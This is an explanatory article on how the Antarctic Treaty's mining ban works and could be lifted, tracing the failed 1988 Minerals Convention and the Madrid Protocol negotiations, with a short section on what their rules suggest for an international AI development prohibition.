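# How the Antarctic Mining Ban Can Be Lifted, and What Its Rules Offer an AI Development Prohibition

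## What does the Antarctic mining ban forbid, and who controls it?

The Antarctic mining ban is a rule of international law that forbids mineral activity south of 60° South latitude. It is Article 7 of the Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty (the Protocol), which 26 states adopted in Madrid on 4 October 1991 and which took effect on 14 January 1998. The ban has no end date. From January 2048, when the Protocol will have been in force for 50 years, certain states may call a conference to review it, but nothing lapses on that date. The Australian Antarctic Program, which runs Australia's work on the continent, calls the "50-year ban" a common misconception and traces it to these review provisions.

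### The 1959 Treaty and the seven claims

The Protocol supplements the Antarctic Treaty, which twelve states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed in Washington on 1 December 1959. The treaty came into force on 23 June 1961, when the last of the twelve ratified it. The official text, the United Nations' *The Antarctic Treaty* (1961), has fourteen articles. They reserve the area for peaceful purposes, ban military bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests, guarantee freedom of scientific investigation, and prohibit nuclear explosions and the disposal of radioactive waste. None of them mentions minerals. Governments agreed on a convention to regulate mining in 1988 (the Minerals Convention), but it never took effect, and they later banned mining outright in the Protocol.

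Seven of the twelve signatories claim territory on the continent: Argentina, Australia, Chile, France, New Zealand, Norway and the United Kingdom. Some of the claims overlap, as the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan notes in *Environment* (2026), and other countries, including Japan, recognise none of them. The United States and Russia have not claimed territory, but according to the Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty (2020), each maintains a "basis of claim", meaning that it reserves the grounds for a possible future claim.

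Article IV of the Treaty preserves all these positions. A state that signs does not give up its claim or basis of claim, or weaken its rejection of other states' claims. The second half of the article removes the usual reason to compete by providing that no activity while the Treaty is in force can support or weaken a claim, and that no state may make a new claim or enlarge an old one. If Chile builds a station on land that Britain also claims, the station does not strengthen Chile's claim, and Britain does not weaken its own by leaving the station alone. Article IV suspends the dispute over ownership only for as long as the Treaty is in force, and does not settle it.

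Scientists can work in Antarctica without settling who owns the land. Mining is harder because somebody has to grant the licence, collect the royalties and keep rival miners off the site, and those are things that owners do. If Australia licensed a mine in the territory it claims, it would be acting as sovereign over land that other parties do not accept as Australian. Any plan for Antarctic mining therefore raises the question of sovereignty that Article IV put aside. To avoid reopening that question by accident, Article 20(2) of the Protocol bars any court or tribunal that hears a dispute about the Protocol from ruling on anything within the scope of Article IV.

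### Who has a vote

Fifty-eight states are parties to the Antarctic Treaty, but only 29 of them, the Consultative Parties, take part in its decisions. They meet every year at the Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting. These figures come from the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's list for January 2026, and the count did not change at the meeting in Hiroshima that May.

The twelve original signatories hold their seats unconditionally. Under Article IX(2), a state that joined later keeps its seat only while it demonstrates its interest in Antarctica by doing substantial scientific research there. The article gives a scientific station and an expedition as examples but sets no threshold. The Protocol added a second condition. Since 1998, the Consultative Parties may not act on a state's request for a seat until that state has joined the Protocol. Bulgaria, for example, acceded to the Protocol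 (the equivalent of ratification for a state that did not sign) on 21 April 1998, according to the Dutch government's treaty register, Verdragenbank's *Protocol on environmental protection to the Antarctic Treaty*, and gained consultative status that June.

The existing members must also agree to admit the newcomer, and politics can override the legal criteria. Canada, Belarus and Türkiye all applied in Hiroshima without success. *The 2026 Deadlock Over Consultative Status Under the Antarctic Treaty* (Ferrada, 2026) describes how Russia questioned whether Canada does enough research, given that it has no dedicated Antarctic infrastructure. Belarus faced doubts about its scientific output, but its support for Russia's invasion of Ukraine, a Consultative Party, had already made admission politically difficult. In Ferrada's account, the Canadian and Belarusian applications have each made opposition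 to the other more likely. The next regular chance comes in May 2027, when the parties meet in Incheon.

The other 29 parties may attend the annual meeting, and 15 of them did so in Hiroshima, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Host Country Communiqué* (2026). Those that have joined the Protocol may also sit on its advisory Committee for Environmental Protection. But none of the 29 can block a decision or send inspectors. Belonging to the Treaty does not by itself bind a state to the mining ban, because the Protocol is a separate agreement that each state must join. In 1999 the Consultative Parties adopted a resolution urging the remaining states to join it. The Consultative Parties themselves are all bound, because the Protocol could not take effect until every state that was a Consultative Party in 1991 had ratified it, and no state has since been able to become one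 without first joining the Protocol.

A change to the ban made through a review conference also needs ratification by all 26 states that were Consultative Parties when the Protocol was adopted. All 26 still have that status, with the Russian Federation in the Soviet Union's place. Bulgaria, Ukraine and Czechia are the only states to have become Consultative Parties since.

### One sentence and its edges

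Article 7 of the *1991 Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty* (Centre for International Law, 1991) reads in full: "Any activity relating to mineral resources, other than scientific research, shall be prohibited."

On a plain reading, the words "any activity relating to" cover a company's search for ore and its test drilling as well as mining itself. They apply to operations of any size, clean or dirty, so an operator cannot escape Article 7 by showing that its project would do no harm. Most other activities in Antarctica fall under Article 8, which requires an environmental impact assessment beforehand and lets a project go ahead if it passes. Mineral activities other than research cannot be approved this way.

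The exception for research is the weakest part of the sentence. Article 1 of the Protocol defines seven terms, but not "mineral resources" or "scientific research". Geologists studying how the continent formed and prospectors looking for oil may both run seismic surveys, which map buried rock by bouncing sound off it. The ship and the data could be identical, with only the purpose differing, and a government can describe its purpose as it likes.

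Inspection helps somewhat. Any Consultative Party may send observers into any station at any time, and Article 14 of the Protocol gives them access to the records it requires. The United States used this right in January 2026 to inspect sites including Australian, Chinese, Indian and Russian stations. But observers may board a ship only where it loads or unloads cargo or people in Antarctica, so they may not board a survey vessel working offshore.

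The ban does not cover harvesting ice. The Final Act of the 1991 meeting, reproduced in the handbook chapter *Protection of the Antarctic Environment*, records what the delegates agreed alongside the treaty text. According to its sixth paragraph, they did not consider ice harvesting to be a mineral resource activity. If harvesting ever became possible, every part of the Protocol except Article 7, which contains the ban, would apply to it. Towing icebergs to a dry country, for example, would still require an impact assessment.

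A government also cannot accept the Protocol's other environmental rules without accepting the mining ban in Article 7. Article 24 prohibits reservations, which are statements a government makes on joining a treaty to exclude or change the effect of a provision for itself. The Final Act still allows declarations, for instance about how a state will fit its own laws to the Protocol, as long as they do not purport to change the Protocol's legal effect for that state.

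If one party accuses another of mining, the accused party cannot refuse to have the case heard. The two must first consult. If they have not agreed on a way to settle the dispute within 12 months, either may submit it for a binding decision. The case goes to the International Court of Justice if both have chosen that court alone, and otherwise to a tribunal of three arbitrators. The tribunal can order emergency measures to prevent serious harm to the environment. However, the delegates of 1991 understood that it would not determine damages until rules on liability had entered into force. The parties finished an annex containing such rules in 2005, but it has not yet entered into force.

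### From adopted text to binding law

A treaty text can exist for a long time without binding anyone, as that stalled annex has. A draft becomes law through three separate events, and the Protocol's own dates show that these can be far apart.

The Consultative Parties adopted the Protocol's final wording on 4 October 1991, after negotiations that began in Viña del Mar, Chile, in November 1990. States could sign it from that day until 3 October 1992. Signing expressed support but did not bind a state to the Protocol.

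A state commits itself by ratifying, and each government ratifies separately, once its domestic procedures allow. Australia, which had campaigned for the ban, needed legislation (December 1992) and then regulations (March 1994) before it ratified on 6 April 1994. Argentina had ratified in October 1993, and Belgium followed in April 1996. Austria signed on the first day but, according to Verdragenbank, did not ratify until 27 July 2021, almost thirty years later.

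A treaty binds the states that have ratified it once it enters into force. Under Article 23, the Protocol would enter into force on the thirtieth day after all 26 Consultative Parties of 1991 had deposited their ratification papers with the United States government, which keeps the treaty's records. Japan deposited its papers on 15 December 1997 and the Protocol entered into force thirty days later, on 14 January 1998, so Japan's deposit must have been the last one needed. Austria's delay did not hold up the Protocol because Austria was not a Consultative Party, but a similar delay by any of the 26 would have.

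The ban did not become law until more than six years after its adoption. The delegates had expected a delay and agreed in the Final Act that the existing constraints on mineral activity should continue in the meantime. The 50 years before a review conference run from entry into force rather than from adoption in Madrid, so they end in 2048.

### Consensus and unanimity

Reports on Antarctic meetings often treat consensus and unanimity as the same thing. Jiji Press, in *Antarctic Treaty Meeting in Hiroshima Fails to Reach Accord* (2026), reported that decisions there required unanimity. The meetings decide by consensus, which Ferrada defines as the absence of a formal objection, so a delegation that dislikes a proposal but stays silent lets it pass. Under unanimity, that silence would block the proposal because every state has to agree.

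When a country openly objects, the two rules give the same result. In Hiroshima, an overwhelming majority wanted to list the emperor penguin as a specially protected species, but the proposal failed after China and Russia opposed it, according to Jiji. Ferrada calls this blocking power a de facto veto. Outsiders do not always learn quickly who used it. Walters (2026), in *Antarctica's 'Ice Curtain' actually cracks as secretive Treaty meeting minutes released*, treated the early publication of the Hiroshima minutes as news.

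Consensus and ratification have different effects when a government is reluctant or indifferent. The delegates in Madrid adopted the Protocol by consensus, so a doubtful state only had to refrain from objecting. To bring the Protocol into force, the same state had to put the text through its own legal process and deposit a document in Washington. Amending the Antarctic Treaty is stricter from the start, because Article XII requires the "unanimous agreement" of the Consultative Parties and then ratification by each of them. The Protocol uses the same procedure for changes at any time, including changes to the mining ban. The review conference that becomes available in 2048 can adopt changes by majority vote, but these also need ratification, and any one of the 26 states can block them by not ratifying.

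### The interest for AI prohibitions

An AI prohibition here means an international agreement that forbids a defined class of AI development, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power. Its designers face the same choice as the negotiators in Madrid. A ban with a fixed expiry date ends on that date even if the danger is as great as ever, while a ban with no way out requires governments to give something up permanently before they know what it might later be worth or how safe it might become. If a ban is meant to last until conditions change, it needs a rule for deciding when they have changed. The treaty must specify who can raise the question, whose agreement is needed, what has to be in place before the ban ends, and what a state may do if it wants the ban lifted and others refuse. The Protocol answers each of these questions in writing, and 26 governments ratified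 it even though they could not agree on who owns Antarctica.

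## How would the 1988 Minerals Convention have decided on mining?

The *Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities* (1988), or Minerals Convention, never took effect, but it contains the only detailed procedure for Antarctic mining that governments have adopted. Article 3 allowed no mineral activity outside the convention's rules, and no exploration or extraction without an approved contract called a management scheme. The American law professor Oxman (1989), in *Evaluating the Antarctic Minerals Convention*, called this "what amounts to a legally binding moratorium". Governments could lift the moratorium for one area and one mineral at a time.

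The permission a company needed would have depended on the stage of its work. Prospecting meant looking for promising areas with surveys, samples and holes no deeper than 25 metres. Exploration meant drilling or digging further to find out whether a particular deposit was worth mining. Development meant extracting the deposit, and included any pilot plant, processing, storage and transport. A company would have needed a permit to explore or develop, but not to prospect, and it could have applied for one only after governments had opened the area.

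The Office of Technology Assessment (1989), which advised the US Congress, published a second detailed analysis, *The Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities*. Oxman originally wrote his article as a study for the office, so any agreement between the two analyses is not independent confirmation. Oxman and the office both judge the convention largely by what it would have done for the United States.

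### The conditions in Article 4

Under Article 4, no project could start until the decision-makers had enough information to judge its likely effects. They then had to conclude that it would not significantly harm air quality, water quality, or regional or global climate and weather, and would not significantly change the atmosphere, land, sea, or any population of animals or plants. It also could not put endangered species at further risk or seriously threaten places of special scientific, historic or wilderness value. The decision-makers had to count the combined effects of other mines and other human activity, so they could reject a project that would have been harmless on its own.

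Before mining could begin, the convention also required safe technology, enough environmental monitoring to notice damage and change the operation in response, and the capacity to deal with accidents.

These rules put the burden of proof on the applicant. If nobody knew what lived on a stretch of seabed, drilling there would have been off limits because the information was inadequate, even if no opponent could name a species drilling would harm. The Office of Technology Assessment contrasted this with the 1980 convention on Antarctic marine life, which allows fishing unless a specific rule prohibits it. The office expected the information requirement to be one of the biggest deterrents to opening an area.

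A favourable judgment could still be wrong. The office conceded in *Polar Prospects*, the full report that contains its chapter, that even strong standards could not guarantee that no accident would happen.

### Liability and inspection

Article 8 made the operator strictly liable for environmental damage, meaning that it had to pay even if it had not been careless. The exceptions were damage from an exceptional natural disaster, an armed conflict or a terrorist attack. If the sponsoring government could have prevented the damage by meeting its obligations, it owed whatever the operator could not pay.

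The negotiators left the rest of the liability rules, such as possible limits on payments and a compensation fund, to a separate protocol. Under Article 8(9), no government could apply for an exploration or development permit until the protocol was in force for that government. The members of the Commission, the convention's main decision-making body, had to adopt the protocol by consensus. A government that opposed mining anywhere in Antarctica could therefore have held up every such application by refusing to agree on liability, without voting on a mine. The delay might have been long, as the long-stalled liability annex to the Madrid Protocol suggests.

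Article 12(8) prohibited exploration and development in an opened area until there was effective provision for inspecting it. Under Article 51(6), no government could apply for an exploration permit until general rules on suspending and cancelling management schemes were in effect. Article 13 closed some places altogether, including the sites the Consultative Parties had already set aside for special protection.

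### The Commission and the regulatory committees

Each of the 22 states that were Consultative Parties on 25 November 1988, when the Minerals Convention opened for signature, would have had a seat on the Commission if it joined the Convention. Other parties could have held a seat while they did substantial research relevant to decisions about mining, or while they sponsored exploration or development.

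The Commission needed three-quarters of the members present and voting for most matters of substance, but Articles 22 and 41(2) required consensus to open an area. If the chairman expected a formal objection, he had to consult the members and try to broker a compromise. If the objector held out, the area stayed closed. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the United States had wanted no single-state vetoes. Its negotiators accepted this one so long as no state would have a veto in the bodies that took over after companies had begun to invest.

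Those bodies were the regulatory committees, one for each opened area. A committee normally had ten members, four claimant states and six non-claimants. At least three of the ten had to be developing countries. Any state with a claim in the area had a seat and could nominate the other claimants. The United States and the Soviet Union, the two states with a basis of claim, always held two of the six non-claimant seats. If a government had an application before the committee but no seat on it, it joined as an extra member.

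A committee could be unable to act if a country claiming the area had not joined the convention. Rothwell (1990) reasoned in *The Antarctic Treaty System* that without New Zealand, no committee could consider mining in the Ross Dependency, which New Zealand claims.

The most important committee votes required separate majorities among claimants and non-claimants. The table assumes 22 Commission members, ten committee members and no abstentions.

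| Decision | Votes needed | Smallest group that could block it |
|---|---|---|
| Commission opens an area | No formal objection | 1 member |
| Commission takes most other decisions of substance | 17 of 22 | 6 members |
| Committee adopts guidelines for its area | 7 of 10, including 2 claimants and 3 non-claimants | 3 claimants, or any 4 members |
| Committee approves a management scheme | 7 of 10, including 3 claimants and 4 non-claimants | 2 claimants, or 3 non-claimants |
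| Committee takes other decisions of substance, such as suspending a mine | 7 of 10 | Any 4 members |

Abstentions could have made blocking easier, because the majorities counted only members who voted yes or no. Oxman calculated that with two to four abstentions, three votes instead of four would have blocked an ordinary committee decision.

### An oil application in the Ross Sea

Suppose that the convention had entered into force with all 22 states as members, and a Japanese oil company became interested in the Ross Sea. The location is plausible. As Rothwell recounts, the research ship *Glomar Challenger* found methane and ethane there in 1973, the first major evidence that Antarctica might hold commercial petroleum. Japan does not recognise New Zealand's claim to the sector. According to *Polar Prospects*, only a deposit of world-class size and quality would be profitable.

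The company first needs a government to sponsor it, which is Japan if the company is established under Japanese law, has its management in Japan and is under Japan's effective control. Japan notifies the Commission at least nine months before prospecting begins, and describes the area, the methods, the likely impacts and the emergency plans. Prospecting doesn't need anyone's approval. If Chile is worried, it can ask Japan for clarification, and if the answer does not satisfy it, it and five other members can call a meeting of the Commission. The Commission can then restrict prospecting, but only with 17 votes and through rules that apply to all relevant operators. Six states can therefore block a restriction and keep prospecting going.

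Prospecting gives the company no right to any oil it finds, but the company can keep commercially valuable data to itself for ten years, or longer if Japan certifies that the data are still valuable. The Antarctic Treaty requires scientists to share their results, so the convention gave a company some reason to admit that it was prospecting rather than call its survey scientific research.

If the survey looks promising, Japan asks the Commission to open a precisely defined area for oil. The request has to describe the geology and the local environment and include a detailed assessment of the likely impacts. An Advisory Committee, to which every party can send a technical expert, examines the proposal. A Special Meeting of all the parties then has 21 days to report on whether opening the area would be consistent with the convention. Neither body can block the request, but any single member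 of the Commission can.

A member is supposed to object only if it thinks opening the area would be inconsistent with the convention. Its real motives would be hard to challenge, because Article 57(5) bars tribunals from reviewing how the convention's institutions use their discretion. Oxman expected governments with other reasons to object to use environmental doubts as a pretext. An oil exporter might want to keep a competitor off the market. The Soviet Union might demand a stake in the project. New Zealand might insist on a share for one of its own companies, to establish that nobody can drill in its sector without it. Article 41 gives such demands some basis, because it requires the Commission to set out opportunities for other parties to take part in joint ventures.

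Governments also had reasons not to use the veto. A government that hopes to open an area one day will hesitate to veto another's, and objectors will face more pressure as the world's need for the oil grows. Oxman thought that governments could reach consensus with enough patience, perhaps after a trial in a small area of little economic or environmental importance. But he saw that even a trial would mean deciding in principle that Antarctica need not stay closed, and he doubted that governments agreed on that.

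Japan could also threaten to leave, since any party may withdraw on two years' notice. But a company about to spend heavily on drilling wants exclusive rights that other states will respect. Outside the convention, New Zealand is the obvious government to grant them, and Japan would have to accept New Zealand's claim, or at least stop contesting it, to benefit. Oxman made this argument about the United States and suggested that Congress enact a fallback licensing system in advance, so that other governments would take a threat to withdraw seriously.

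Suppose that Japan persuades everyone. The Commission opens the area for oil alone, and anyone who wants a different mineral there has to make a new request. It then sets up a regulatory committee, perhaps with New Zealand, Australia, Chile and the United Kingdom in the claimant seats, and the United States, the Soviet Union, Japan, Sweden, Brazil and India in the others. The committee divides the area into blocks, sets fees and deadlines, and writes guidelines for exploration and development. Any three claimants can block the guidelines. As an extreme example, Oxman imagined them demanding that the guidelines follow the mining law of the state that claims the area.

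Japan can now apply for an exploration permit, as long as the liability protocol is in force for it and the rules on suspension and cancellation have taken effect. The committee draws up a management scheme. Article 46 gives the sponsor and the local claimant a special role in this, though Oxman found its wording unclear. The scheme sets the company's environmental safeguards, insurance, payments similar to taxes or royalties, and duty to remove its equipment afterwards. New Zealand and Chile can together defeat the scheme, as can the United States, Brazil and India together.

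If the scheme passes, the company gets its exploration permit without delay, along with the exclusive right to explore its block and, once it has a development permit, to extract the oil. Any member of the Commission can call for a review within a month. However, the Commission can only check the scheme against its earlier decision to open the area and the relevant measures, and if it finds a conflict, it can only ask the committee to reconsider.

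Once the company has found oil, Japan applies for the development permit. The committee considers only whether the plans have changed, whether they would have unforeseen impacts, and whether the management scheme needs modifying as a result. Under Article 54(5) it must issue the permit if it approves modifications, "or if it does not consider that such modifications are necessary".

If the committee is split, the convention can be read in two ways. On the first reading, a committee without seven votes for a modification has not found one necessary, so it must issue the permit. On the second, deciding to keep the existing scheme is itself a decision under Article 54(5), and Article 32 requires the same double majority for it as for the original scheme. New Zealand and Chile could then stop the company after it had spent its exploration money. The Office of Technology Assessment considered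 Article 54 ambiguous on how the committee would make this decision.

Finally, suppose the oil field does more damage than the committee had judged acceptable. Under Article 51, the committee must suspend the work and then modify or cancel the scheme, but only once seven of its ten members have voted that the damage has gone that far. Japan has one vote and needs only three allies to block that finding, so the high voting thresholds also make it hard to stop work once a field is open. New Zealand could start arbitration, because no party can opt out of disputes about environmental protection, but the arbitrators could not substitute their own discretion for the committee's.

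### Vague terms and small committees

Environmental groups objected to words such as "adequate" and "significant", which governments could interpret to suit themselves. The Office of Technology Assessment agreed that the words were subjective, but replied that the negotiators would have struggled to agree on anything more specific and that the new institutions could define the terms as needed. That explains the vagueness, but it would not reassure anyone who distrusted the institutions. The consensus rule is a better answer to the objection, at least when the Commission decides whether to open an area. If one government out of 22 thought the risk of a spill was significant, the area would stay closed. The same government would need allies in a committee, and might not have a seat on it.

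Mining companies also disliked the vagueness, because they could not tell what levies, royalties and liabilities they would face. The office answered that the management scheme would settle much of this before a company committed large sums. That is true of the financial terms, which the committee could later revise only if the sponsor consented or the scheme allowed it. But the development permit would have remained uncertain because of the confusion in Article 54.

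Environmental groups, including the Antarctic and Southern Ocean Coalition, feared that a small committee would favour miners because its members would be governments looking for a deal. They wanted the Commission to have the final say. The Office of Technology Assessment replied that the Commission might not be any more protective, and that the Commission could balance each committee when it appointed the members. But Article 29 limits those appointments. On a Ross Sea committee, it gives four seats to New Zealand and its nominees and two to the United States and the Soviet Union, which leaves the Commission only four to fill. The Commission had more control earlier, when it decided whether to open an area. Any member could refuse until the others accepted strict conditions, and the committee's guidelines had to be consistent with those conditions.

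Others thought the claimants had got too much. According to the office, no earlier Antarctic agreement had given claimant states special rights because they were claimants. The Minerals Convention gave them reserved seats, a say in who filled the other claimant seats, a role in drafting the management scheme and possibly an argument for special treatment when the Commission distributed surplus revenue. They were also more likely to get a seat, since seven claimants shared four places while fifteen other states shared six. In return, a claimant that ratified gave up any prospect of exclusive rights to the minerals in its sector. The office expected the argument over which side had gained more to stay unresolved.

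Oxman was more concerned about the consensus rule. It guaranteed that no area would open over American objections, and came close to guaranteeing the same for any well-founded environmental objection, but it didn't ensure that any area would ever open. He still thought the convention had an advantage over a complete ban. In a serious shortage, he argued, a government under enough pressure might ignore or denounce a treaty that prohibited all mining, and then mine with no international supervision. A treaty with a procedure for granting permission would give that government a reason to stay. This argument depends on governments believing that they could get permission. If some member would always object, a country desperate for oil would have had no more reason to stay in the convention than to respect a ban.

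## Why did the Minerals Convention fail, and how did a ban replace it?

The Treaty handbook's chapter *Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities* dates the mining issue to 1970, when prospecting companies asked about searching the ocean around Antarctica and the Consultative Parties first discussed what to do. At their ninth regular meeting, in 1977, the Parties agreed to urge their own citizens and companies, as well as other countries, not to explore for or extract Antarctic minerals while the Parties made progress towards an agreed regime under which mining might be permitted.

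This request, Recommendation IX-1, was weak. A government could comply by urging its companies to stay away, even if they ignored it. The restraint also depended on progress in the talks, so if the talks stalled, a government could have argued that the restraint had lapsed. But there was little pressure to test it. In 1979 experts convened by the parties thought commercial extraction was unlikely in the foreseeable future, except for offshore oil and gas.

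Formal talks opened in Wellington in June 1982 and took six years. When the delegates adopted the Minerals Convention on 2 June 1988, they also renewed the restraint and widened it. All 33 states at the meeting, including 13 without a vote, agreed to urge others to refrain from mineral activities as defined in the convention, which included prospecting. The 1977 request had not mentioned prospecting by name. The new request was to last until the convention's "timely entry into force", and the delegates did not say what would happen if it never entered into force.

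### Article 62 and its nine vetoes

Under Article 62, the convention would enter into force thirty days after 16 of the 20 states that had attended the final negotiating session as Consultative Parties had ratified it. Two more states became Consultative Parties later in 1988, but their ratifications would not count towards the 16. The 16 had to include five developing countries, eleven developed countries, and "all the States necessary" to establish the convention's institutions for every area of Antarctica.

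This last requirement created the veto. The institutions included the regulatory committees, and any member with a claim to a committee's area had a seat on it. If Australia stayed out, nobody could fill its seat on a committee for the Australian sector.

That argument has a gap, because Article 29 gives the seat to "the member, if any" that claims the area. The words "if any" presumably allowed for the one sector of Antarctica that no state claims. But a lawyer could have argued that they also covered a claimant that had not joined, and that the committee could therefore meet without it.

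The delegates ruled this reading out in the Final Act of the 1988 meeting. They agreed that the institutions could not be complete unless the seven claimants had joined, along with the United States and the Soviet Union, the two states with a basis of claim (Antarctic Treaty, Article IV(1)(a) and (b)). At least four of the states that recognise no claims also had to join, and the whole group had to include at least three developing countries.

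So nine states had a veto, although people at the time usually counted seven. Malthus (1989) wrote in *Ice convention 'closes a gap'*, an article in the New Zealand newspaper *The Press*, that all seven claimants had to agree, and did not mention the two superpowers. The handbook's introduction to the convention also mentions only the claimants.

Smaller countries could have blocked the convention by acting together. It needed ratification by 16 of the 20 countries, so any five could have stopped it by refusing. The 16 also had to include five developing countries. Article 62 did not list which countries counted as developing, but if they were Argentina, Brazil, Chile, China, India and Uruguay, any two of them could have blocked it.

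The way the talks began helps explain such a demanding rule. The handbook chapter attributes the parties' decision to start negotiating, in 1981, to a paragraph that dealt with their positions on sovereignty. Without a veto, a claimant might have been unable to stop other governments from licensing mines on land it considered its own. But the rule included no deadline and no way around a refusal, and a state could veto the convention simply by not ratifying it.

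### From Canberra to Madrid

Australia and France were present when delegates adopted the convention by consensus, and neither blocked it. The convention opened for signature on 25 November 1988. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988), nine states signed that day, including the Soviet Union, while the United States, Britain, Chile and Argentina indicated they would follow within days. Nineteen states eventually signed, but none ratified.

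On 22 May 1989 the Australian prime minister, Bob Hawke, announced that Australia would not sign the convention, which was based on the assumption that mining might be compatible with protecting the Antarctic environment. His government rejected mining altogether and, according to the Australian Antarctic Program, sought consensus for a ban within the Antarctic Treaty system.

France took longer to settle its position. Malthus reported on 22 June that France had also said it would not ratify, but that its government had not yet firmly decided whether to sign. That August the French prime minister, Michel Rocard, joined Hawke in declaring that mining was incompatible with protecting Antarctica, and their joint initiative pointed to the continent's value for monitoring global change. Two of the nine states with a veto were now campaigning against the convention.

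Hawke's announcement stunned Antarctic diplomats, according to Jackson (2023), whose thesis draws on previously closed Australian government records. Peter Wilkniss, who ran polar programmes at the US National Science Foundation, told Malthus that the opposition was "very unexpected". He said that the United States and New Zealand had led the negotiations in good faith and that the convention had satisfactory safeguards. He did not expect any mining for 20 or even 50 years, because nobody had found any mineral resources.

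The US administration turned down Hawke's plan in June, but a joint resolution introduced in the Senate that September called for talks on a new agreement to protect Antarctica fully. Congress later passed it, and President George Bush signed it in November 1990. The British government pressed ahead with a bill to put the convention into domestic law, although the opposition withdrew its support for the policy. Ministers in New Zealand, which had chaired the negotiations, criticised the Australian decision. For a time, New Zealand hoped that France would join the convention after all and leave Australia isolated.

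The two sides met in Paris in October 1989, at the regular meeting of the Consultative Parties. Australia and France submitted a joint proposal, and Britain, Chile and New Zealand submitted their own papers. The parties agreed only to hold a special meeting in 1990 to "explore and discuss" proposals for comprehensive environmental protection. Governments that still preferred the convention could accept this because it did not commit anyone to a ban.

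The special meeting ran from 19 November to 6 December 1990 in Viña del Mar, Chile. The Norwegian ambassador Rolf Trolle Andersen, who had chaired the main committee at the last session of the minerals talks, submitted the first draft of what became the Protocol. The Protocol and the Minerals Convention are closely related, despite their opposite conclusions about mining. As the handbook chapter *Protection of the Antarctic Environment* explains, the Minerals Convention had turned many voluntary environmental recommendations into binding duties. Negotiating it led the parties to see the value of codifying and extending the earlier measures.

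Negotiations resumed in Madrid in April 1991. By then Britain had moved towards the Australian position. In Hansard (1991), the official record of the British Parliament, the junior foreign minister Tristan Garel-Jones claimed credit for a proposal to build consensus around a moratorium. He said almost all of Britain's treaty partners favoured it.

### Why Australia refused

Two shipping disasters preceded Hawke's announcement. The Argentine ship *Bahia Paraiso* sank in Antarctic waters early in 1989, and the *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil in Alaska that March. Wilkniss cited both to explain the "second thoughts" about the convention, along with the rise of parties with environmental platforms in Australian and European elections. The spills help explain the timing, but not why Australia was the country to refuse, since the *Exxon Valdez* spill was in American waters and the US government kept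 supporting the convention.

Darby (2023), in *Non-state actors in the Antarctic treaty system*, argues that environmental groups were the main force behind the convention's defeat. They had promoted a "world park" in Antarctica, and Darby credits them with getting many of their own objectives adopted in place of the convention's. Jackson is more sceptical of giving any one party the credit. He argues that nobody could have predicted or orchestrated the circumstances of 1989 and that many people made use of them, and he notes that some of those involved later claimed that they alone had saved Antarctica.

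Article 62 makes Darby's and Jackson's accounts easier to reconcile. It meant that the campaigners had to turn only one of nine governments against mining. They had not persuaded most governments by the middle of 1989, but they did not need to. Years of campaigning could make a ban thinkable to all nine, while local politics decided which would take it up first. This also fits Jackson's emphasis on chance, because the campaigners could not have known which government it would be.

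In Australia, the decision seems to have come from the politicians. The Strategist's *The Madrid Protocol at 25* (2016) says that Hawke acted against his officials' advice and under pressure from several sides, including from the opposition leader, John Howard. If both main parties were competing for voters who cared about the environment, refusing the convention carried little political risk at home. It also cost little money, if Wilkniss was right that mining was decades away.

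Some observers suspected Australia of self-interest. Blay and Tsamenyi (1990), in *Australia and the Convention for the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities*, considered possible economic as well as environmental reasons for the refusal. Australia claimed about 42% of the continent's land area, according to Sorensen (1991) in *U.S. targets last wilderness*. It would have given up any prospect of exclusive rights to the minerals there by ratifying the convention.

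That is a good reason for a claimant to dislike the convention, but a weaker reason to prefer a ban, under which Australia would get no revenue. The oil that attracted the most speculation was in the Ross and Weddell seas, which lie mainly off sectors claimed by other countries. Sorensen repeated a 1979 estimate by a Gulf Oil representative that the most promising parts of those seas held around 50 billion barrels.

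The case that Australia acted mainly to protect revenue or trade is much weaker than the case for domestic environmental politics. A ban would make more economic sense if the aim was to protect Australia's existing mines from competition. The international lawyer William Bush hinted at this motive in his endorsement of Jackson's *Who Saved Antarctica?*, where he referred to "a mining industry out to protect its patch". But Australian miners attacked the draft ban when it appeared in 1991, which would be strange if they stood to gain from it. Concern about sovereignty may have made it easier for ministers to abandon the convention.

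### The American objection to Article 25

One veto was enough to defeat the convention, but Australia needed the agreement of every other Consultative Party, including the United States, to create a ban. Jackson observes that rebuilding consensus proved far more complicated than blocking the convention.

President Bush had called for a new environmental agreement when he signed the Antarctic Protection Act on 16 November 1990, three days before the Viña del Mar meeting (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1990). But he wanted a ban that future governments could lift. In a floor statement reproduced by Vote Smart, a member of Congress later accused him of sending negotiators to Madrid in the spring of 1991 to seek a ban of perhaps 20 or 30 years, even though Congress had legislated for an indefinite one. The speaker was attacking the administration and may have exaggerated, but the chief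 American delegate, Curtis Bohlen, also stressed that the ban could be changed.

The April session ended with a draft that went further. The Los Angeles Times' *Exploitation of Antarctica Banned* (1991) described it as a tentative agreement to prohibit mineral activity for at least 50 years. Delegates were to take it home for review before a final vote on 23 June, the thirtieth anniversary of the Antarctic Treaty's entry into force. Bohlen appeared content, telling The Christian Science Monitor (*Antarctic Mining Ban Gains Ground*) that "it is not a permanent ban" because future generations would have the chance to change it.

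In mid-June, just before the final vote was due, the United States objected to the procedure for making such a change. According to Sorensen, the United States would not accept an article that gave every signatory a veto over mining, and proposed that any country could leave the Protocol on two years' notice. Sorensen wrote for the Australian newspaper *Green Left* and relied on Greenpeace, which was campaigning against the American position.

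Garel-Jones confirmed to the House of Commons on 26 June that the dispute was over the review article, then numbered 24. The parties had failed to agree on it, and the United States had asked for more time to consider how they could amend a minerals ban. When the MP Eric Martlew asked whether Washington now wanted majority voting, Garel-Jones declined to answer for another government, so it is uncertain whether the United States asked for that as well as an easier exit from the ban.

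The request for a two-year exit was less radical than it seemed to Greenpeace, because Article 65 of the Minerals Convention already allowed any party to leave on two years' notice, for any reason. The convention was hard to amend. Under Article 64, nobody could propose an amendment for the first ten years, and after that every member of the Commission had to ratify an amendment before it could enter into force. The United States had therefore accepted a veto over amendments in 1988, but in an agreement it could leave on two years' notice. The April draft, as Sorensen described it, included a veto but no right to leave.

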